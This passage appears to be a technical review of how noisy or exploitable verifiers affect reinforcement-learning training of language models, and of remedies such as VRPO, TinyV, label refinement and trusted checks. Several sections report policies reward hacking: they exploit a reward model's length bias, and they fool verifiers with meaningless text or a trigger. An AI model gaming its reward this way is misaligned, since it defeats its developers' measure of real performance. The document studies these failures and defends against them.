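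The ablation includes no clean runs, so it cannot show directly whether clipping protects against noise. The scores suggest that it mostly doesn't. As J dropped from 0.7 to 0.3, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping, 9.7 with DAPO's limits and 8.4 with PPO's. Clipping apparently improved training by a similar amount whatever the noise level. Gupta and Joshi infer from this that part of the large losses El Mansouri and colleagues measured in their main experiments may come from training without clipping.

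Tight clipping performed worse than no clipping, and its score fell by 15.9 points over the same range. The run lasted only 50 steps, which may have been too few for the model to learn with such small updates.

### Larger groups

More rollouts per prompt average out independent errors, but not errors that the rollouts share. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. By the formula used earlier for judges' votes, eight such rollouts contain only 1.70 independent observations of the verifier's error. Sixty-four rollouts contain 1.86, and no group can exceed 1/0.53, or 1.89. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts would therefore take eight times the computation and add practically no information about the shared part of the error.

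The correlation depends on the type of answer. It was close to zero when the checker only had to allow for differences in formatting, such as a unit or a degree sign. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for answers with more structure, such as fractions, square roots and intervals. Larger groups should therefore help with formatting errors, but help much less when the checker cannot parse fractions.

If a verifier rejects the wrong answers in a group and a shared error makes it reject all the right ones too, every rollout gets a reward of 0, and more rollouts for that question cannot restore the signal. Using the same computation on more questions may be better, because a different question may not cause the same error. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open problem.

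### VRPO: filtering noise in the critic

PPO's critic is another place to filter noise. If V_t is the critic's prediction at token t and r_t is the reward at that token (zero until the last one), PPO computes the advantage as

δ_t = r_t + γ V_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ determines how much the advantage relies on the critic. With γ and λ both at 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic supplies only a baseline. With λ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.6 percent in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, and changes in the critic's predictions make up nearly all the rest. The critic is trained on many similar answers, so its predictions can smooth out random errors in the rewards. But it learns from the same noisy rewards and may learn the errors too.

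*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to the critic that are intended to prevent this. It appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

The first change is an information bottleneck. The critic compresses what it has read into a random vector z. It computes a mean and a spread for z, draws z from the corresponding normal distribution, and predicts the reward from z alone. Its loss is

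prediction error + b × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution)

The second term penalises the information z carries about the text, so the critic tends to keep features that predict rewards across many answers and drop details that only help it fit individual mistakes. The weight b sets the strength of the compression and is separate from the penalty on the policy.

The second change ties the critic to the meaning of the text. A frozen output layer from a language model turns the critic's internal state into word predictions. One extra loss encourages confident predictions, and another encourages predictions that match the actual words. Both apply only to tokens where the critic is uncertain. This is meant to keep the critic's attention on important words when the rewards are unreliable.

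For the mathematics experiments, the original model answered each problem five times, and an answer became the label if it appeared at least three times. The wrong labels were therefore the model's own common mistakes, which are a harder test than random flips. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, Minerva-Math and AMC 2023.

| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
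| None (before training) | 37.4% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 23.3% | 59.3% |
| PPO | 33.9% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.5% | 61.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 39.6% | 61.6% |
| VRPO | 41.3% | 63.9% |

VRPO did best with both models, beating PPO by 7.4 and 5.5 points. Its lead over Dr. GRPO is less secure. With Qwen2.5-7B, that lead depends on AIME, where the 10-point difference is three of the 30 problems, and Dr. GRPO had the higher average on the other three tests. With Qwen3-8B, VRPO was ahead on all four. VRPO also had the highest average on three science and factual tests, but no algorithm scored above 5 percent on any of them. One of these tests, GPQA, normally offers four choices, so guessing would score 25 percent.

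The comparison has no runs with true labels, so the gains could come from a critic that improves PPO whether or not the rewards are noisy.

The largest difference appeared in a dialogue task with a trained reward model. Policies trained with PPO and GRPO exploited the reward model's bias towards long responses, and their final scores in conversations with GPT-4o fell to 40.1 and 36.2 percent. VRPO finished at 83.8 percent, with responses that stayed at about 95 tokens. The untrained policy had scored 85.9 percent and VRPO's best reported score was 88.1 percent, so VRPO mainly prevented a collapse. It may have filtered out the reward model's bias or just changed the policy less. Comparing VRPO with PPO under a heavier KL penalty or with early stopping would help to distinguish these explanations.

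The bottleneck seems to contribute little. In a smaller mathematics experiment, the average score was 38.5 percent with a critic that had only the bottleneck, and adding the language losses on 80 percent of tokens raised it to 42.4 percent. But 2.5 of those 3.9 points come from four of the 40 AMC problems, and Zhu and colleagues chose 80 percent after comparing several percentages on the test problems.

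### Entropy regularisation in multimodal models

The study of noise-robust regularisation in Gupta and Joshi's survey, *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concerns models that process images as well as text. It adds a term to GRPO's objective that depends on the policy's entropy. For the first 800 of 1,000 steps, the term rewards varied outputs, which should stop the policy from settling early on wrong labels and keep the rollouts in a group different enough to compare. For the last 200 steps, it rewards confident outputs, so that the policy consolidates what it has learned.

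The main task was to find the element in a screenshot that an instruction describes. Xu and colleagues trained on 500 examples from the ScreenSpot dataset and tested on another 500. To make a label wrong, they moved the target box to a random place where it did not overlap the original. The table shows how many points the entropy schedule added to plain GRPO.

| Model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 100% wrong |
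|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +0.4 | −5.6 | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | +3.0 | +6.6 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +1.4 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +2.6 | +2.6 | +8.6 | −2.6 |

With half the labels wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 80.2 percent with the schedule and 76.2 percent without it, compared with 82.2 percent for plain GRPO with correct labels. Qwen2-VL-2B, the weakest model before training, did much worse with the schedule at every noise level.

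This study does include all four kinds of run, and they do not show that the schedule helps specifically against noise. Averaged over the four models, it added 1.9 points both with correct labels and with half of them wrong. On a second task, recognising pet breeds, it changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by less than a point at every noise level. The schedule also needs tuning. Switching at step 500 instead of 800 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with correct labels, and reversing the two stages lowered it by 3.8.

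Plain GRPO was already fairly robust to these wrong labels. Xu and colleagues suggest this is partly because a capable policy rarely picks the wrong box, so these labels are mostly inactive in the sense explained earlier.

### Five algorithms with half the labels wrong

Zhu and Kang tested the harder case of active labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half the labels replaced by the model's own mistakes and compared plain GRPO with five alternatives.

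| Algorithm | What it changes | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Drops the division by standard deviation and answer length | Removes biases in GRPO's weights |
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Reweights tokens, by a factor of at most 2, when the sampling and training software give them different probabilities; also includes DAPO's changes | Removes another source of error from the update |
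| DAPO | Replaces groups whose rewards are all equal; lets probabilities rise further than they can fall | Uses more informative groups and keeps outputs varied |
| SAPO | Replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one | Makes updates steadier |
| Forward correction | Weights accepted and rejected answers using the true noise rate | Corrects the expected update for random errors |

None of the five algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all three of MATH-500, AIME and AMC, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. This criterion is strict, because a method that helped a lot on only one test would fail it. But the training curves were also nearly indistinguishable from plain GRPO's, and no algorithm solved more problems than plain GRPO when given several attempts at each. On AIME, plain GRPO and the five alternatives showed signs of collapse after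 400 steps, while the run with correct labels kept improving.

However, the experiment is a weak test of clipping. According to the listed settings, each batch of 64 problems produced a single update. The ratio between new and old probabilities is 1 when an update begins, apart from small software differences, so DAPO's wider limit and SAPO's gradual one had little effect on the update.

DAPO's filter can increase the share of mislabelled questions in training. Suppose half the questions have correct labels and the policy solves these 95 percent of the time. With 16 rollouts per question, all the answers are right in 44 percent of these questions' groups, and DAPO replaces those groups. Suppose the other half have wrong labels, which the policy matches 40 percent of the time. Nearly all of their groups contain both rewards and stay in training, so the share of mislabelled questions rises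 from 50 to 64 percent.

Forward correction uses the same weights for correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, so it still pushes the policy towards the wrong label on the mislabelled ones.

Forward correction did no better with natural errors. Zhu and Kang applied it to BIRD's database questions, using their measured error rate of 62 percent. The five models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected labels, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points below for plain GRPO. One, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

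### Why repeated errors survive

Suppose a question comes up ten times during training, and each correct set of rewards moves the policy one unit towards the right answer. If every visit has an independent 25 percent chance of reversing the rewards, the policy moves five units towards the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The average progress grows in proportion to the number of visits, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If the question instead has a fixed wrong label that the policy often matches, every visit moves the policy away from the right answer, so the errors don't average out.

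Halving every update halves the movement in both cases but does not change its direction. More rollouts make the push towards a wrong label more consistent. Countering that push requires information from elsewhere, such as correctly labelled questions that teach a transferable method or a reference model that already prefers the right answer.

This suggests that whether regularisation is worth trying depends on the type of error. For independent errors, moderate clipping and more rollouts can help if unstable updates are limiting training. For an exploitable bias, constraining the policy makes most sense when it already performs well and could get worse by more than it could improve, as in the dialogue experiment. For wrong labels, the entropy schedule helped most of the models on screenshots, where the wrong targets were random places that a capable policy would seldom choose.

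## When is it better to repair the labels or the verifier?

Repairing the verifier or the labels adds outside information that regularisation lacks. It helps most when the verifier misgrades a whole class of answers or when the answer key is wrong. Repairs require computation or human checking, and some of them introduce new errors.

### A second check on rejected answers

A rule-based checker for mathematics rarely accepts a wrong answer, so a developer can recheck only the answers it rejects. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for this second check. The model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". An answer earns a reward if either the rule-based checker or the model accepts it.

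They also measured the rule's errors during GRPO training by having two larger language models recheck its rejections. Early in training, the rule rejected all eight rollouts for 50 percent of the questions, while the larger models rejected all eight for only 35 percent. For the other 15 percent of questions, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but learned nothing from it.

The table shows accuracy in percent after training with and without TinyV. It also includes an alternative that takes less compute, which is to keep the rule but train on questions whose answers are easy to check.

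| Policy | Training | All four tests | Hard-to-verify test | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule alone | 51.8 | 58.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule and TinyV | 54.5 | 68.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule alone, easy-to-check questions | 49.2 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule alone | 57.2 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule and TinyV | 60.0 | 69.1 | 56.9 |
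| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule alone, easy-to-check questions | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.9 |

TinyV added 2.6 and 2.8 points on average and made each training step only 6 percent longer. Most of the gain came from a test that Xu and colleagues built from questions that rules often misgrade. On the other three tests, the gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the easy-to-check questions worked just as well. The rule graded those three tests, however, so it may have missed some right answers in unusual forms. But the set-up favoured TinyV, because the training questions were ones where the rule had already rejected right answers.

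*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with a different rule, Math-Verify, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This hybrid raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 percent but increased training time by 25.7 percent. The distilled model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which probably explains much of the extra time. Xu and colleagues also tried a reasoning version of TinyV but found it too slow.

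Whether a second check raises J depends on how many right answers the rule rejects. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, J changes by

(rule's ρ−) × (share of its false negatives that the second check accepts) − (share of wrong answers that the second check accepts)

If the rule rejects 10 percent of right answers and the second check recovers 60 percent of those, the recovered answers add 0.06 to J. The second check still lowers J overall if it accepts more than 6 percent of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported, so its effect on J is unknown.

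The second check can help more where rules perform badly. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47 percent of right answers, so recovering 60 percent of the right answers it rejected would add 0.32 to J. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.0 percent on GPQA after training on these questions with a hybrid verifier, compared with 41.4 percent after training with the rule alone.

Mathematical answers can also be hard to check with rules. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and o3 was right in 94 percent of them, according to human labels. This figure excludes cases where the two agreed, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a strong model verifier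 is crucial for training on such answers.

### Why did a much better classifier add only 0.8 points?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the xVerify verifiers on answers that 15 language models gave to questions from 17 benchmarks. They added equivalent versions of the mathematical answers and varied the answers' closing sentences in more than 1,000 ways. The verifiers were over 95 percent accurate. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than Math-Verify, but replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

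The main reason is probably that the policy adapts to the rule. The classification test contains answers from many models in many formats, and xVerify is good at finding the final answer in long, untidy responses. A policy in training can make this skill unnecessary by writing its answers in a format that the rule can parse. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to put their final answers in a box, which helped the answers pass Math-Verify.

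Even if the policy did not adapt, making the verifier a few percentage points more accurate would save little computation. Suppose the rule rejects 14 percent of right answers at random, the better verifier rejects 5 percent, and neither accepts wrong ones. By the earlier variance formula, a policy that solves half its problems needs 33 percent more rollouts under the rule than with clean rewards, and 11 percent more under the better verifier. If training lasts long enough, policies trained with either one could reach nearly the same accuracy.

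A better verifier should help most when the policy cannot avoid a rule-based verifier's errors by changing the format of its answers. For example, putting the final answer in a box does not help if the verifier cannot recognise that two formulas are equivalent.

### When a more accurate verifier makes training worse

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On answers that the rule had rejected, this raised the model's recall from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned model by answering with single symbols and meaningless text. The policy's best average score was 55.6 percent, compared with 57.3 percent when trained with the original model, and its accuracy later collapsed. On the science questions, it finished slightly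 below its starting score.

A 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify did not have this problem. Throughout training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest this makes it harder to manipulate, because text in the answer cannot steer the verifier's reasoning. In a separate test with deliberately worthless answers, two xVerify models accepted at most 1.1 percent of each of the six main types, while some models that reasoned first accepted far more.

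The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also accepted several types of worthless answers more than 20 percent of the time, although the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find these errors. A stronger policy might find them, so testing the verifier with worthless answers is useful even after a successful run.

### Replacing wrong labels during training

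A better verifier cannot help if the reference label it compares answers with is wrong. Yang and colleagues introduced Online Label Refinement (OLR) in April 2026 to correct such labels with the policy's own answers.

On each pass through the data, the policy answers every question eight times. OLR records the most common answer (the majority answer) and the share of rollouts that gave it. For the first few passes (five by default), training uses the original labels. After that, OLR replaces a label with the majority answer if two conditions hold. First, a straight line fitted to the recorded shares must have a slope of more than 0.05 per pass. Second, the current majority answer must be the one that has most often been the majority in the past. If either condition fails, OLR uses the original label for that pass.

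Suppose a problem's label is 36, but 42 is the most common answer in each of six passes. The number of rollouts that answer 42, out of eight per pass, is two, two, three, four, five and five. Their share rises from 0.25 to 0.625, with a fitted slope of 0.089 per pass. Both tests succeed, so 42 replaces 36 as the label. In the sixth pass, the five rollouts that answered 42 then get a GRPO advantage of +0.77 each, and the other three get −1.29 each.

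The slope test is informative because the original label gives no reward for answering 42. If that answer becomes more common anyway, the policy has probably learned something from other questions that also applies to this one. When most other labels are right, this is good evidence for 42. But if many labels share a mistake, that mistake can spread between questions in the same way.

The slope test also fails in two cases. If the policy gives the right answer in seven of eight rollouts on every pass, the slope is zero and a wrong label stays in place. And because a share cannot exceed 1, no slope can stay above 0.05 for more than 30 passes, so all the original labels would return in a longer run.

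The table adds results for OLR to those from Yang and colleagues' earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base and 800 problems. It shows average accuracy in percent on the six mathematics tests, for active wrong labels (which the policy could produce) and inactive ones. Average accuracy before training was 24.8 percent.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
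|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The average gain was 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. On three tests outside mathematics, the average gains were 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. OLR adds almost no computation because it only counts answers that the policy has already produced.

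The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. With half the labels wrong and active, OLR scored 41.9 percent at the chosen slope threshold of 0.05, but 35.4 percent at 0.025 and 36.8 percent at 0.075, while plain GRPO scored 35.5 percent. The peak at 0.05 is probably partly due to chance. Gains were also smaller with other models: 0.3 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 0.7 and 1.1 points for a distilled Llama. But when Yang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 4,000 problems instead of 800, OLR gained 3.6 and 5.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

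### When can the majority answer be trusted?

Majority voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if the policy is right less than half the time. The chance of a wrong majority then falls exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If a wrong answer is the most common, more rollouts make a wrong majority more likely. This would usually happen in the earlier example of a policy with one common mistake.

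Majority answers are least reliable on hard questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26 percent of MATH-500 questions and 73 percent of AIME 2024 questions.

OLR avoids many of these errors by selecting only the majority answers that pass both tests. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90 percent of the majority answers it selected were right, compared with less than 70 percent of those it did not select. Leaving out either test lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 points. Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on majority answers alone, without the original labels. It scored 36.9 percent, well below the policies trained using OLR with either kind of wrong label.

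When 90 percent of the labels are wrong and active, there are too few correct labels for OLR to work, and the policy ends at about its starting score. Outside labels are then necessary. People do not have to check every question, but their choice of questions matters. In another study from the survey, labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

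Careful relabelling is the safest choice for a small, important data set. Zhu and Kang's corrected database questions produced a larger gain than OLR did on average. Unlike OLR, however, relabelling takes experts' time.

For code, too, it is possible to repair every test suite or only the worst ones. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled programs per task was enough to predict where leaky tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false rewards. The benefit may be small, though, since Zhang found that leaky tests hardly affected accuracy on new tasks.

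### Retraining a judge on answers that fool it

When a language model serves as the judge, a developer can collect worthless answers that it accepts, label them as wrong and retrain the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge this way and then trained a policy against it with ten random seeds. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. Across two data sets, retraining prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused with the original judge.

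The repair was incomplete. The researchers searched for new ways to fool the retrained judges and found some that worked 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. A stronger policy or a longer training run might find them too. The evidence also comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

Huang and colleagues' verifier became easier to exploit after fine-tuning, which is consistent with these results. They trained it on ordinary answers, which taught it to recognise more equivalent expressions but not to reject meaningless text. Retraining data should therefore include worthless answers as well as difficult correct ones, and the final test should use worthless answers not in the training data.

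### Using a trusted checker at intervals

If a trusted checker exists but is too expensive to run on every answer, a developer can use it on some training steps and the flawed verifier on the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task. Where the flawed verifier alone had caused a plateau, using the trusted checker every ten steps was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where the flawed verifier had caused a collapse, using the trusted checker every ten steps only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the checker every two steps.

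The difference makes sense if the collapsing policy relies on wrong answers that always fool the flawed verifier. Such answers still earn a reward 90 percent of the time with a trusted check every tenth step, but only half the time with one every second step. Correct answers earn a reward every time in both cases.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger even when it recovered, because it learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so the steps that used it gave no signal and the policy learned only from the trusted steps. At that point, a developer might as well drop the flawed verifier and train only on the trusted steps.

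The number of trusted checks is also substantial. A run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step needs about 12,800 checks if every rollout is checked at one step in ten, and 64,000 at one step in two.

### Which remedy fits which error?

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, and that no study had shown a remedy to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the 58 studies tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The matches below are therefore tentative starting points.

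| Main error | Remedy to try first | Reported effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule rejects right answers in unusual forms | Second check on rejections | 2.3 to 2.8 points gained | May accept wrong answers |
| Wrong answer key, few questions | Relabelling by experts | 5.7 to 12.1 points gained | Expert time |
| Wrong answer key, many questions | OLR | 3.6 to 3.9 points gained on average | Needs many correct labels and a reliable majority |
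| Judge accepts worthless answers | Retraining on such answers | False positives per run fell from 655 to 42 | New ways to fool the judge remain |
| Exploitable error that nobody can repair | Trusted checker at intervals | Plateaus became delays; frequent checks prevented collapse | Many expensive checks |

For random errors, more rollouts and longer training are alternatives to repair. If a better verifier makes each step take 25 percent longer, it is worth using only if it reduces the number of steps by at least a fifth or raises the final accuracy.

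A remedy for one kind of error can make another worse. For example, a second check reduces false negatives but gives the policy another verifier to exploit. If a mathematics project has a wrong answer key, repairing the key should come first, because a more flexible verifier would only match answers to the wrong reference more reliably.

### What to measure, and when

The most useful measurement before training is to recheck samples of the policy's own answers, separately for those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 700. A trusted person or model rechecks 100 from each group and finds that 10 of the accepted answers are wrong and 14 of the rejected ones are right. Applied to all 1,000 rollouts, these rates give about 30 false positives and 98 false negatives. The policy therefore produced about 368 right answers and 632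 wrong ones, so the false negative rate ρ− is 98/368, or 27 percent, and the false positive rate ρ+ is 30/632, or 5 percent. J is about 0.69.

This calculation should be repeated for each type of question, since a good average can hide poor results on one type. Rechecking answers against the question, not just the reference answer, also reveals wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing a model verifier with deliberately misleading answers and recording how often it returns no valid verdict.

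During training, the same checks show whether the errors are changing. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions and compared the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. If the training reward rises above the trusted reward, the policy may be exploiting false positives. In their runs, this gap opened after about 450 steps on one set of mathematics problems, 400 on another and 200 on the science questions, so a short trial run could have missed it. Comparing only the average rewards can miss errors, because equal numbers of false positives and false negatives cancel out.

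Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates again at the end of training and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one. Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. Training with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier collapsed, for example, but its best score was slightly above the rule's.
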